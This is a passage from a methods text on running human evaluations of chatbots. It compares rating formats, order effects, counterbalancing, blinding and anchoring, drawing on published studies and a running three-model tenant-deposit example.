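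The mixed format can make up for this with greater precision. *SAM Audio* (2025) describes tests of a model that isolates one sound, such as a dog barking, from a recording. Raters heard the outputs of two models, scored each from 1 to 5, and had to choose one if the scores were equal. This made the error margins on the difference between models up to 20 percent narrower than rating one output at a time did. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of ratings, so narrowing them by 20 percent would otherwise take about 56 percent more ratings. The scores still depended on context. The recordings were also only about ten seconds long, which makes them much easier to keep in mind than eight exchanges about a deposit.

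Language models used as judges also seem to benefit from side-by-side comparison. In *MENLO* (2025), they graded responses more reliably when given two together than when given one alone, even if the single response came with three graded examples for comparison.

A forced choice can reveal a preference between two responses with equal scores, because a five-point scale is too coarse to record small differences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had people score two responses to the same prompt from 1 to 5, then say which was better and by how much. Raters couldn't choose a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the raters' combined answers still favoured one of them 45.5 percent of the time.

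Some of these preferences must be real, since a 3 covers a range of quality, but the calculation would produce preferences even if people answered at random. Three to five people judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar answers. If five people pick one side or the other as "slightly better" at random, at least three must agree, so every such pair shows a preference. With three people, all three agree 25 percent of the time. The 45.5 percent is therefore weak evidence of how much detail Likert ratings miss. Still, the extra question adds little work, since a rater who gives both A and B a 4 only has to say which letter they would rather send, and *SAM Audio* reports that it improved agreement.

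### ACUTE-Eval

ACUTE-Eval, which Li and colleagues used in their test of self-chats, is the best-known method for choosing between two whole conversations. In each conversation, the chatbot's messages are in colour and the other speaker's are in grey, because the quality of the other speaker's messages shouldn't count. The rater answers one question, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", and must pick one of the two chatbots. No rater judges more than a few pairs, and no pair of conversations appears twice, so one unusual rater or conversation can't decide the result.

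The method passed two basic checks. When the researchers put the same chatbot on both sides, the choices came out close to 50–50. When they compared seven chatbots and a set of human speakers in all 28 possible pairings, the results formed a consistent ranking, with no case of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

ACUTE-Eval is known for being sensitive because of a comparison with Likert ratings. The researchers used Wizard of Wikipedia, a task in which a chatbot discusses a topic using facts from the encyclopedia, and asked which of two speakers was more engaging. They compared four chatbots and the human speakers in ten pairings. The difference was significant in eight pairings with ACUTE-Eval and in six with Likert ratings.

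The results were less favourable to ACUTE-Eval in the experiment with self-chats, which used PersonaChat, a task in which two speakers with invented personalities get to know each other. Of the nine pairings with published Likert scores, five differed significantly by those scores, but only three did by ACUTE-Eval when its raters read conversations between models and people. ACUTE-Eval found more significant differences than the Likert scores only when its raters read self-chats.

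The two sets of judgments also differ in more than format. Li and colleagues took the Likert scores from earlier papers, in which the raters had held the conversations themselves and answered different questions. The ACUTE-Eval raters only read the conversations, and the researchers had chosen the wording of their questions to produce high agreement. Any of these differences could easily account for a gap of two pairings.

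### Five methods on the same chatbots

Smith and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 2022. They collected all the ratings themselves and used the five methods in the table below to evaluate the same four chatbots. When raters had to choose between conversations, they did so as in ACUTE-Eval.

BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, was expected to win. It was compared with a copy that had no minimum reply length, a version with 90 million parameters, and another 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit posts but not further trained on dialogue. The table shows how often workers chose BlenderBot when asked which chatbot they would prefer in a long conversation.

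| Method | Length | Size | Dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two replies each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choosing between two conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choosing between two self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Marking each reply, one chatbot | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Scoring the conversation from 1 to 5, one chatbot | 58% | 60% | 71% |

No method was best in every comparison. The side-by-side methods did much better when the chatbots differed in the length of their replies, while scores from 1 to 5 did slightly better when they differed in size. Choosing between replies did best when one chatbot had no dialogue training. Smith and colleagues suggest that people notice replies that don't fit the conversation more easily while taking part in it than when reading a transcript later. The answers on which chatbot sounded more human support this. Readers comparing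 conversations with people picked the trained chatbot only 54 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for scores from 1 to 5. Combining choices between replies with choices between self-chats, in a ratio of one to five, gave 80, 54 and 69 percent, about the same as self-chats alone.

Some figures in the table come from direct choices between two chatbots, and others come from ratings of single chatbots. To compare the single ratings, the researchers drew random ratings for each chatbot and counted how often BlenderBot's was higher. Some workers rate more strictly than others, which adds noise that pushes the figures based on ratings towards 50 percent. In a direct choice, the same person judges both chatbots, so these differences cancel out.

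The 93 percent is also high partly because of how the researchers counted wins. BlenderBot won 80 percent of all the choices between replies in that comparison, and 82 percent when they left out the first reply, which is usually a greeting. They then counted which chatbot had won more of the remaining five turns in each conversation, and BlenderBot had done so in 93 percent of conversations. If turns were independent, a chatbot with an 82 percent chance of winning each one would win most of the five about 96 percent of the time, so counting by conversation raises the figure without adding any information about the chatbots.

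Counting by conversation can also make the result less stable. For the chatbots that differed in size, the standard deviation of the win rate across 45-minute blocks of work was 8 points when every choice counted separately and 24 points when the researchers counted by conversation. They went back to separate choices to estimate how much work each method needed to find a significant difference.

Side-by-side choices also took more work than separate ratings. They took about six hours of work for each pair of chatbots and each question, while the chats with a single chatbot took 4.4 hours per chatbot and covered all three questions. At these rates, comparing A, B and C on three questions would take about 54 hours with side-by-side choices and 13 hours with separate ratings. A fourth chatbot would double the first figure and add only 4.4 hours to the second. However, separate ratings produced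 less data, with an average of 68 final scores per chatbot and question, compared with 324 choices between conversations per pair and question.

### Whether a higher win rate means a better method

Smith and colleagues treat a method as more sensitive if it favours BlenderBot more often. This makes sense only if BlenderBot is better by enough to justify that rate. The assumption is reasonable when the other chatbot has no dialogue training and its replies often don't fit. It is much weaker when the other chatbot is the same model allowed to write short replies. If workers like longer text, the 82 percent for self-chats measures how strongly the method brings out that preference.

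Some of the preference for the longer-winded chatbot was probably real, because workers who talked to only one of the two also rated it higher. It averaged 4.19 out of 5 on the preference question, compared with 4.02 for the other, and 4.22 compared with 3.76 for how interesting it was. But a rater who sees two transcripts side by side can tell which is longer before reading either, whereas a user talking to one chatbot has nothing to compare it with. Workers who picked the shorter reply used words like "simple", "short" and "direct" to explain their choice, and their explanations were shorter, averaging 7.7 words compared with 8.9.

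*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models judged spoken responses. When the models compared two responses, they preferred the one with richer content 57 to 85 percent of the time. When they scored responses separately, richer content had no consistent advantage, and one model leaned towards concise answers. The judges were models rather than people, but the result shows that a preference for richer content can depend on seeing a leaner response alongside it.

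If B writes the longest replies in the three-model study, the team could check whether B still leads on pages where the three transcripts are similar in length. If it doesn't, its lead probably depends on length, and users who never see A or C may not notice B's advantage.

A fairer test of the methods would use pairs of conversations in which the better one is already known, rather than assuming that longer is better. Researchers could take good transcripts, insert a contradiction or a wrong date into copies, and count how often raters using each format preferred the original.

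### Behaviour labels in ABC-Eval

Another way to judge a format is to see whether it predicts what users thought of their conversations. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) did this while introducing ABC-Eval, a set of behaviour labels. In the study, 46 students held 400 conversations of about 30 turns with four chatbots chosen in late 2021. The students talked to two chatbots in a row, scored each one, and said which was better.

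Experienced paid raters who hadn't taken part then judged the transcripts. They assessed eight qualities, including consistency, relevance and overall quality, in three ways: scoring the whole conversation from 1 to 5, scoring each reply from 1 to 5, and choosing between two conversations. They also applied 16 behaviour labels to each reply. This gave 40 labels in all.

Four chatbots make six pairs, so each of the 40 labels could show up to six differences. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used only 32 conversations per chatbot for the ratings and behaviour labels, because each side-by-side comparison had 32 pairs of conversations. The table counts the differences that were significant at the 5 percent threshold.

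| Format | Significant differences | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Likert rating of the whole conversation | 18 of 48 | 2.8 minutes |
| Choice between two conversations | 6 of 48 | 4.4 minutes |
| Likert rating of each reply | 26 of 48 | 19.9 minutes |
| Behaviour labels | 53 of 96 | 15.2 minutes |

Choosing between conversations was clearly the least sensitive method. Only six of its 48 tests were significant, and two or three would be significant by chance even if the chatbots were identical. It was also the worst method for predicting which chatbot the students had preferred.

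The researchers' cost estimates imply that the 4.4 minutes for side-by-side choices cover a pair of conversations, so this format was the fastest per conversation. The 15.2 minutes for behaviour labels cover only the smaller set that Finch and colleagues recommend after their analysis, and all 16 labels took 25.6 minutes. Even with the smaller set, labelling behaviour takes over five times as long as giving the whole conversation a Likert rating.

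Labelling behaviours takes longer, but it gives a team a list of faults. About 15 to 20 percent of the chatbots' replies went against common sense, and around 10 percent ignored what the user had just said. Raters also agreed more on most behaviour labels than on the other formats, and the labels for empathy, relevance and consistency predicted the students' opinions well.

But a sensitive label can measure something that users don't care about or don't notice. The label for getting facts wrong separated all six pairs of chatbots, the best result of the 40, yet labels about knowledge poorly predicted the students' ratings of the conversations. The students may not have minded the false statements, or they may have believed them. A team testing A, B and C should care if one of them invents a law, even if the tenant doesn't notice.

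Labels also stop being useful when the behaviour they describe becomes rare. The label for insulting or hateful replies showed no differences between the chatbots because they hardly ever wrote such replies. Current models also rarely make some of the other labelled mistakes, such as writing replies that nobody can understand. For the deposit scenario, the team would need new labels for mistakes current models still make, such as leaving the amount out of the letter or giving bad legal advice.

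### Why the studies disagree

Li and colleagues found choices between conversations more sensitive than Likert ratings on one task, but Finch and colleagues found them less sensitive. Several differences between the studies could explain these conflicting results.

Sample size partly explains why Likert ratings did better than side-by-side choices. With 32 pairs and no ties, one chatbot has to win 23 times, or 72 percent, for the result to be significant. A chatbot that truly wins 65 percent of the time would get 23 wins only about one time in four. With the 324 choices that Smith and colleagues had on average, 56 percent is enough. But Finch and colleagues also had few Likert ratings, so sample size can't fully explain the difference.

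The statistical test may explain more. Finch and colleagues used a sign test for the choices, which counts only which chatbot won. For the Likert ratings they used a t-test, which also considers how far apart the scores are. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, as they assume, a t-test on 32 conversations per chatbot can detect a gap of about half a point. The method of Smith and colleagues converts that gap into a win rate of roughly 64 percent, which is lower than the 72 percent needed with the sign test.

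Ties further raise the share of wins needed for a significant result. Finch and colleagues let raters answer "neither" if they couldn't tell the conversations apart, and a sign test normally leaves out such answers. If eight of the 32 pairs are ties, one chatbot has to win 18 of the other 24, or 75 percent. Li and colleagues and Smith and colleagues didn't allow ties.

Forcing a choice can exaggerate small differences. Liu, Lange and colleagues compared choosing the better of two replies with marking every appropriate one. They calculated that detecting a ten-point difference would take 196 turns with forced choices and 667 with marking. For one pair of chatbots, forced choices split 62 to 38 percent. In one version of the marking format, workers marked the first chatbot's replies in 57 percent of turns and the second's in 51 percent. They marked both or neither in 20 percent of turns. If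 workers had split those turns evenly when forced to choose, the result would have been about 53 to 47.

The larger gap may be chance, since the forced choices came from only 21 conversations. Workers may also have had a slight preference that marking didn't record, or broken ties by something easy to see, such as length. Forcing a choice creates a gap if people all break ties in the same way, but not if they break them at random.

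Conversation length probably matters too. Raters choosing between conversations in ABC-Eval had about 60 messages to read and eight questions to answer, and they finished in a median of 4.4 minutes. That leaves little time to go back and check which chatbot contradicted itself. Smith and colleagues collected conversations of only 12 messages each, and raters answered one question about each pair.

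Finally, the studies compared chatbots that differed in different ways. In the work of Smith and colleagues, side-by-side choices had their largest advantage over Likert ratings when the chatbots differed in reply length. When the chatbots differed in size, Likert ratings did slightly better, as in ABC-Eval. Side-by-side choices may look sensitive mainly when raters can see the difference at a glance. The type of difference between chatbots and the choice of statistical test seem the most likely explanations, but none of these studies varied the possible causes one at a time.

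The disagreement is also narrower than it appears from the totals. In ABC-Eval, side-by-side choices and Likert ratings of whole conversations each showed one significant difference in overall quality, and raters agreed more when choosing. Choices did worse on specific qualities such as grammar and emotional understanding. It is more natural to ask which of two long conversations is better overall than which is more grammatical.

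### Newer tests of the formats

More recent comparisons use material other than conversations. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested three formats on translations from Chinese to English and from English to German. Professional translators marked the errors in one translation, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or simply chose the better of two. The same three people judged each translation in every format, so differences between raters can't explain the results.

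Raters agreed only slightly more when choosing the better of two translations than when marking errors in one translation at a time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.24 rather than 0.22 for Chinese, and 0.24 rather than 0.23 for German. When raters marked errors in two translations side by side, agreement was 0.25 for Chinese and 0.36 for German. All three formats gave stable rankings of the translation systems, and choosing cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation. In both side-by-side formats, agreement was highest for the shortest passages, which fits the suspicion that long conversations are hard to compare.

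The most useful finding is that when an error appeared in both translations, translators who saw the two separately often missed it in one or classified it differently. They marked such errors identically only 24 percent of the time for Chinese and 40 percent for German, compared with 67 and 78 percent when they saw the translations side by side. Behaviour labels for conversations could be inconsistent in the same way, since ABC-Eval raters labelled one conversation at a time. If A and C give the tenant the same wrong deadline, a rater who sees them on different days might catch only one of the mistakes.

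In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, people also agreed more when choosing between two items than when scoring them. Individual raters' rankings correlated with the group's ranking at 0.78 to 0.92 for choices and 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. The improvement is modest, and agreement on choices depends heavily on which pairs people see. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people choosing between image captions agreed 95 percent of the time, partly because many pairs had one good caption and one bad one. Similarly, high agreement that model A is better than a poor model would be little evidence of how well raters can tell model A from model B.

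For the three-model study, these results support keeping the mixed format and adding two or three behaviour labels to each page. Raters would check all three transcripts for the same faults, such as a missing amount or an invented law, before giving any scores. They would then be less likely to penalise one model for a mistake and overlook the same mistake in another.

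## Shuffling, order effects and anchoring

When a page shows three transcripts, which one a rater reads first can change the scores. This is an order effect, meaning any change in a judgment that comes from when or where an item appears. Four kinds of order matter in a rating study: the order of transcripts on the page, pages in a rater's session, questions under each transcript, and turns within each conversation. The team can rearrange all of these except the turns, which have to stay in the order they happened.

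Order can influence raters in several ways. With a primacy effect, early items count most, as when a rater likes A's letter and then only skims B's and C's. With a recency effect, the latest item counts most, as when a rater scores the page with C's letter fresh in mind and A's half forgotten. Contrast pushes a judgment away from its neighbour, so B's ordinary letter seems excellent right after a terrible one from C. Anchoring pulls a judgment towards a number or example seen earlier, so a rater who gives the first transcript of the session a 4 may keep later scores close to 4. These effects can offset or reinforce one another, so a team can't predict which position will do best.

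Raters may also read meaning into the order. In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of programmers using GitHub's coding assistant, participants believed that the tool had ranked its suggestions, with the one closest to what they wanted at the top. Raters could easily assume the same about three transcripts, so it helps to tell them on the page that the order is random.

Page order matters most when raters see one model at a time. Li and colleagues warn that the first systems people evaluate affect their later scores, which is one reason Likert ratings from different papers are hard to compare. In the three-model study, each page shows all three models, so if a rater starts out harsh or generous, this affects A, B and C alike. The team should still shuffle the scenarios for each rater, or everyone will reach the same ones last.

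### Shuffling and counterbalancing

With simple shuffling, a computer draws a random order for every page. With counterbalancing, the team assigns the orders by plan, so that each model appears equally often in each position. In the three-model study, the team could assign the 120 pages like this:

| Scenarios | One rater sees | Another rater sees | The remaining rater sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 scenarios | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, A, B |
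| The other 20 | A, C, B | C, B, A | B, A, C |

The three orders in each row form a Latin square, in which each item appears once in each position. Each model therefore comes first on 40 pages, second on 40 and third on 40.

Either row alone would put each model in each position equally often, but it wouldn't balance which model comes directly before which. In the top row, C comes directly before A on two of every three pages and never directly before B, so if C's mistakes make the next conversation look better, A gains an advantage over B. The bottom row reverses this. Across both rows, each model comes directly before each of the others on 40 pages.

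Balancing neighbours in this way takes one square for an even number of models and generally two for an odd number. For four models, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put each model once in each position and once directly before each of the others.

The team should assign scenarios to rows at random and give each rater a mix of columns. A rater who only got orders from the left-hand column would see A first on every page. A would then benefit if that rater strongly preferred whatever came first, and after a few pages the rater might realise that the first transcript always came from the same model.

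Simple shuffling does nearly as well in a study of this size. A would usually come first on between 30 and 50 of the 120 pages. If coming first raises a model's rating by 0.3 points, and A comes first 50 times and B 35 times, the imbalance adds less than 0.04 points to A's lead over B. Shuffling is less dependable within a single scenario. All three raters would see the same model first in about four of the 40 scenarios, or one in nine, which could mislead a team that wants to know where each model does badly.

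Small samples can also end up unbalanced even when the order is randomised. *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, randomised which of two persuaders came first, but the correct answer came second in most of the cases that human annotators saw. We therefore can't tell from their choices whether people favour the second position.

Counterbalancing helps most when the judge has a strong position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested this with language models that picked a score from a list. Each model judged every item ten times, with the scores either rotated evenly through the positions or kept in the same order. Rotation brought the results detectably closer to human ratings in 8 of 12 tests and never made them worse, but the improvements came from the judges with the strongest position bias.

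### What balancing achieves

Suppose raters add a constant bonus, b, to whichever transcript is on the left. If each model is on the left on a third of the pages, every model's average rises by b/3, so the differences between the averages are still correct. With a bonus of 0.3 and true averages of 3.5 for A and 3.4 for B, the team would measure 3.6 and 3.5. If A had been on the left every time, the team would have measured 3.8 and 3.4, a gap four times the true one.

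Position does more damage to side-by-side choices. Suppose A would win a share p of choices against B if only quality mattered, but in a share s of cases raters simply take the transcript in a favoured position. In a balanced study, A is in that position half the time, so it wins half of those choices:

observed win rate = (1 − s)p + s/2

With p = 0.60 and s = 0.20, the observed win rate is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.58, so A's lead over an even split shrinks from ten points to eight. The number of judgments needed to detect a lead is inversely proportional to the square of the lead. The team therefore needs (0.10/0.08)², or about 1.56, times as many judgments, which means 625 if 400 would have been enough before. If position decided 40 percent of choices, the team would need about 2.8 times as many.

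Balancing stops position from changing the winner, because the observed rate is above 0.50 whenever p is, but it can't recover the information lost in those choices. Without balancing, the wrong model can win. A would win 68 percent of comparisons if it were always in the favoured position, but only 0.80 × 0.60, or 48 percent, if it were always in the unfavoured one, and B would then seem better.

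The size of a lead is less trustworthy than its direction, because s may vary between comparisons. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined language models choosing between texts, with each pair shown in both orders. Position decided from 8 to 84 percent of the items, with a median of 40 percent. Llama 3.1 70B preferred its own product descriptions 83 percent of the time on items where it made the same choice in both orders, but only 63 percent of the time across all trials, because position decided 72 percent of those items. If position affected human raters as unevenly, A could have the same true advantage over B and C but a much smaller observed lead over one of them.

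The bonus may also depend on the model. If raters skim B's long transcript only when it comes last, B loses points in that position that A and C wouldn't lose. Balancing the order limits this to a third of B's pages, but B's average is still lower than it would be if raters always read the whole transcript.

Even a constant bonus stays in each individual score. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) separates quality from position by comparing the two orders of the same pair, and the same arithmetic works for people. Let d(A, B) be the score of the left-hand transcript minus that of the right-hand one when A is on the left, and d(B, A) the same difference when B is on the left. Then

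content part = ½[d(A, B) − d(B, A)]

order part = ½[d(A, B) + d(B, A)]

Suppose a rater gives conversation A a 4 and conversation B a 3 when A is on the left, but gives both a 4 after they are swapped. A leads by 1 point in the first order and 0 in the second. The average, 0.5, is the part of the original lead that came from A's quality, and the other 0.5 came from its position.

The paper separates the effect of order from the effect of content in a neural network trained to predict which of two replies people prefer. The effect of order was on average 1.5 times as large as the effect of content. The network had appeared to be 95.2 percent accurate only because the test always put the preferred reply first.

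### How much position affects human raters

Measured position biases in people are mostly small, and the favored position varies. In the data that Wang and colleagues collected for *HelpSteer2-Preference* in 2024, people preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent, a difference of 5.1 points. Weak preferences account for 3.7 of those points, as people rated the second response "slightly better" in 18.5 percent of tasks and the first in 14.8 percent.

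This would be expected if position acted as a tie-breaker, but it doesn't cleanly measure position bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have had a recency bias, or that stronger models may have supplied the second response more often. The helpfulness scores show a similar imbalance, with the second response scoring higher in 39.3 percent of tasks and the first in 33.9 percent. Either explanation would produce this imbalance too, since people scored each response with both in front of them.

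*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger and newer collection, shows no overall bias. It contains judgments of 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 people, on a scale from −3 (first response much better) to +3 (second response much better). The average was −0.003. For the 8,857 pairs about computer code, it was −0.128, which favours the first response. That is a small effect, but too large to be chance with so many pairs. Stronger models may again have been in one position more often, so this doesn't prove that programmers favour what they read first.

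Different kinds of raters may have different position biases. *Style Over Substance* (2023) found that crowd workers tended to prefer the first of two answers, while experts tended to prefer the second and declared more ties. *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence* (2025) reports a preference for messages that came first. A team therefore can't apply a position correction from someone else's study to its own raters.

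A fixed order makes position bias impossible to measure. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered multiple-choice questions from several collections, including GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that always had the correct answer first. People chose the first option 38.2 percent of the time on those questions and 20.9 percent on the others, where the order was random. The higher figure could reflect knowledge of science, a habit of picking the first option once people noticed the pattern, or both. The choices alone can't separate these explanations because the first option was always correct.

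### Checking for order effects

Researchers can check for order effects by putting the same model in both positions, since any preference must then come from something other than the model. Li and colleagues did this with ACUTE-Eval and found a near-even split whether they asked which speaker was more engaging, more interesting or more human.

An even split between left and right is reassuring, but a small test can easily miss a modest bias. With 100 choices, a true 55–45 preference for one side would be statistically significant only about one time in seven. Biases that cancel out can also produce an even split. If half the raters always picked the conversation on the left and half always picked the one on the right, the result would be 50–50 even though nobody had judged the conversations.

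Showing some pairs a second time with the positions swapped would reveal this problem. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. It hid the models' names, put each model equally often in each position, and repeated 10 percent of the pairs with the answers swapped. On average, the human verdicts stayed the same more than 90 percent of the time. GPT-4 was similarly consistent, but the language-model judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) kept their verdicts in only 64.8 percent of comparisons.

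Swapping a pair reverses any verdict that depends on position alone. Consistency above 90 percent therefore means that s, the share of such verdicts, is below 0.10, and that less than a quarter more judgments are needed. Individual raters may have been less consistent than that, because each verdict in *PARIKSHA* combined three people's votes. They also read single answers of at most 300 words, whereas a rater comparing sixteen-turn conversations has more to remember.

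Raters can also change their minds for reasons unrelated to position. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) showed sets of responses in reversed orders but didn't repeat any in the same order, and acknowledges that it therefore couldn't separate order effects from random variation. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) included such repeats, using a language model as the judge. The model picked the same winner 98.6 percent of the time when the researchers sent 493 identical comparisons again. When they swapped the positions, 8.8 percent of verdicts changed in one set of comparisons and 8.5 percent in another, so most of those changes must have come from the order.

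People are likely to be less consistent than that model. If they changed 8 percent of their verdicts when shown identical pages again, a 10 percent change on flipped pages would be little evidence of an order effect. The direction of the changes also matters, because similar numbers of reversals can occur with or without a bias towards one side. The model in *JEV versus LLMs* favoured the second position in the set where it changed 8.8 percent of its verdicts, but had almost no overall preference in the other set.

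The team comparing A, B and C could repeat 12 pages in the same order and 12 in a different one, but so few repeats would reveal only a large order effect. The counterbalanced study is a better test because it has 120 scores for each position, spread evenly over the three models. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the team should be able to detect an advantage of about a quarter of a point for the first position over the last, without any extra reading.

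### Labels, records and blinding

The labels on a page should reveal nothing about the models. In ACUTE-Eval, Li and colleagues called the two sides "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". Each label should stay with its position, so that "Speaker 1" is model A on one page and model C on the next. If the same model were "Assistant X" throughout the session, raters would soon form an opinion of Assistant X and might stop reading its transcripts carefully. Raters could still prefer "Speaker 1" because of its number or its place on the left, but balancing how often each model appears in each position cancels both effects.

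For every page, the team should record each model's position, the rater, when in the session the page appeared, and the order of the questions. It can then compare a model's scores when it was shown first with its scores when it was shown last. This would help to separate the two explanations that Wang and colleagues offered in 2024, because comparing a model with itself excludes differences between models.

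Records also let other researchers reuse the data, though careless filtering can reintroduce the position problem. *Copilot Arena* (2025) shows programmers two code suggestions, one above the other in random order, and records which they accept. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reuses these choices but keeps only the cases in which the programmer accepted the second suggestion, because people may accept the first without looking at the alternative. This filter is sensible, but it makes the second suggestion the winner in every pair. An automatic judge that always chose the second suggestion would get a perfect score unless the researchers shuffled the pairs again.

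Hiding models' names doesn't guarantee blinding, because models have recognisable habits. One chatbot that Smith and colleagues tested used frequent greetings, and a current model might begin every reply with a compliment or divide it with headings. Raters can remember such a model from earlier pages and score it accordingly, even if they don't know which company made it.

Raters may recognize a model's answers even when its name is hidden. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people compared answers from ten models with expert answers to 62 questions. The researchers hid the models' names and varied the order with a balanced Latin square. But the raters had collected the answers themselves by pasting each question into each model's website, so they may have remembered which model wrote some of them.

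The study also contains something close to a same-model check, because ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot were both running GPT-5.2. Their scores for departing from the expert answers were 80.4 and 79.9 percent. This is weak evidence that the ratings were fair, since eight of the ten models scored between 77.6 and 80.5 percent and these two would probably have matched anyway.

Blinding is especially important when the researchers have a stake in the result. *Testing the Testers* (Andrés, Fedorov and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings of phone conversations simulated by three companies' products. Three of its five authors worked for Evalion, whose product won. The researchers hid the companies' names and put the recordings on the left or right at random. These precautions stop listeners from favouring a company by name, but someone who hears several calls may still recognise a product by its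 voice.

In the three-model study, the team should delete any sentence in which a model names itself or its maker. It should leave the headings and compliments, since real users would see them too. At the end of the session, the team can show raters a few transcripts and ask which ones came from the same model. If raters do clearly better than guessing, the blinding was incomplete, and the team should be careful about treating the judgment of each page as independent.

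### Anchoring on a reference score

Some studies show raters an example with a score attached, so that everyone uses the scale in the same way. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) tested whether such an example also pulls ratings towards its score. Each of 77 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers read 50 short Reddit conversations and rated three chatbots' replies to each one for readability and coherence, giving 300 ratings per person. The workers used magnitude estimation rather than a fixed scale.

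The experiment had a 2×2 design. It varied whether workers saw a reference reply with a value of 100 for both qualities, and whether they answered the two questions on one screen or on separate screens. The researchers assigned workers to the four groups at random.

| Screen and reference | Workers | Mean rating | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions, no reference | 18 | 58.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
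| Both questions, reference of 100 | 22 | 72.94 | 0.921 | 0.855 |
| One question, no reference | 18 | 61.25 | 0.874 | 0.151 |
| One question, reference of 100 | 19 | 69.02 | 0.835 | 0.727 |

The agreement figures are intraclass correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement. When both questions were on one screen, the reference raised the mean rating by 14 points and increased agreement on both coherence and readability. When the questions were on separate screens, it raised the mean by about 8 points, and agreement rose greatly on coherence but fell slightly on readability.

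The reference seemed to affect readability more than coherence. With both questions on one screen, the mean readability rating rose from 64.97 to 83.13, and the mean coherence rating rose from 52.89 to 62.74. The chatbots' replies were the same in every group, so better replies can't explain the increase.

However, higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. Workers with no reference have to invent a scale, so 60 may mean "good" to one person and "poor" to another. With a reference, everyone knows what 100 means, so some of the increase may come from workers using the scale as intended. Workers also always saw the number and the reply beside it together, so the experiment can't show which of them had the effect. Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing them separately.

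The higher agreement in the experiment does not necessarily mean that the ratings were more accurate. Suppose three raters would give a dull but correct reply 45, 60 and 80 without a reference. After seeing a lively reference reply worth 100, each marks the dull one down for not resembling it, and they give 30, 32 and 35. They now agree much more closely, but they are measuring resemblance to the reference. The researchers could not tell whether ratings made with or without the reference were closer to the replies' quality, because they had no independent measure of it.

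Santhanam and colleagues also compared workers who had talked to chatbots in earlier studies with those who had not. With both questions on one screen, the experienced workers averaged 80.40 with the reference and 48.01 without it, a much larger gap than in the full groups. With one question per screen, the workers without that experience showed the larger effect. These subgroups are too small to support a conclusion. The averages of 80.40 and 48.01 each come from five people, and one person using a different scale could change such an average considerably.

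An anchor can also have more effect when people see it before the relevant information. In an experiment on numerical estimates, *Bias by Necessity* (2026) showed people an anchor either before or after the information they needed. It measured how far each estimate was from the anchor, relative to the distance between the anchor and the true value. This averaged 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came afterwards. The participants weren't rating chatbots, but the result is a reason not to show raters another rater's score, or a model's average so far, before they have read the transcripts.

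A rater's answer to one question can also affect the next. Santhanam and colleagues found that this effect was stronger when both questions were on one screen, which suggests that separate screens are safer. But Smith and colleagues suggest that seeing questions together may have helped their workers tell qualities apart. The workers distinguished more between how interesting a chatbot was and how human it seemed when they answered both questions side by side about one chatbot. When they chose between two chatbots' replies and answered only one question, the results hardly depended on which question it was. However, the two formats also differed in other ways.

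If raters in the three-model study check each transcript for an invented law before scoring its helpfulness, they will have the invented law in mind when they score it. That may be desirable, since a tenant should care about invented laws. The comparison stays fair as long as the questions come in the same order for A, B and C. The team could have half the raters score helpfulness first to find out how much the order matters.

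### The order of turns

Raters may give more weight to the end of a conversation than to its beginning. Smith and colleagues used linear regression to estimate how strongly workers' marks for each reply were related to the score they gave at the end of the chat. The relationship was generally stronger for later replies. Smith and colleagues also summarise earlier psychological research, which found that recency effects are strongest when people give their judgment immediately, as these workers did.

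The regression doesn't prove that the workers were biased, because giving later replies more weight may have been reasonable. The first replies were often greetings, which are weak evidence of how good a chatbot is, and a chatbot can only repeat or contradict itself in later replies. The workers had also just taken part in the conversation, whereas people reading a finished transcript can scroll back to the start, so the result may not apply to them.

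A recency effect could still distort the comparison of A, B and C, because the three conversations end differently. By the eighth exchange, the tenant may be asking A for small changes, while B may have only just finished its letter. A rater who mostly remembers the ending would then compare A's small changes with B's whole letter.

Counterbalancing can't help with this, because every rater reads the turns in the same order. The team could instead give a second group of raters the same transcripts without the last two exchanges. If B leads with the full transcripts but not with the shortened ones, its lead depends on how the conversations end. The team can then read those endings to see whether B did something useful there or just finished later.

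## Rater instructions and question wording

Suppose the team comparing A, B and C puts this at the top of every page:

> Read the three conversations and rate how helpful each AI assistant was, from 1 (not helpful) to 5 (very helpful).

This leaves raters a lot to decide. One may reward a friendly tone, while another cares only whether the tenant has a letter to send. They may also differ in whether they look up the law on deposits or believe whatever the assistant wrote. Their scores will then differ partly because they interpreted the task differently.

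### A clearer instruction

A usable version is longer, but raters only have to learn it once:

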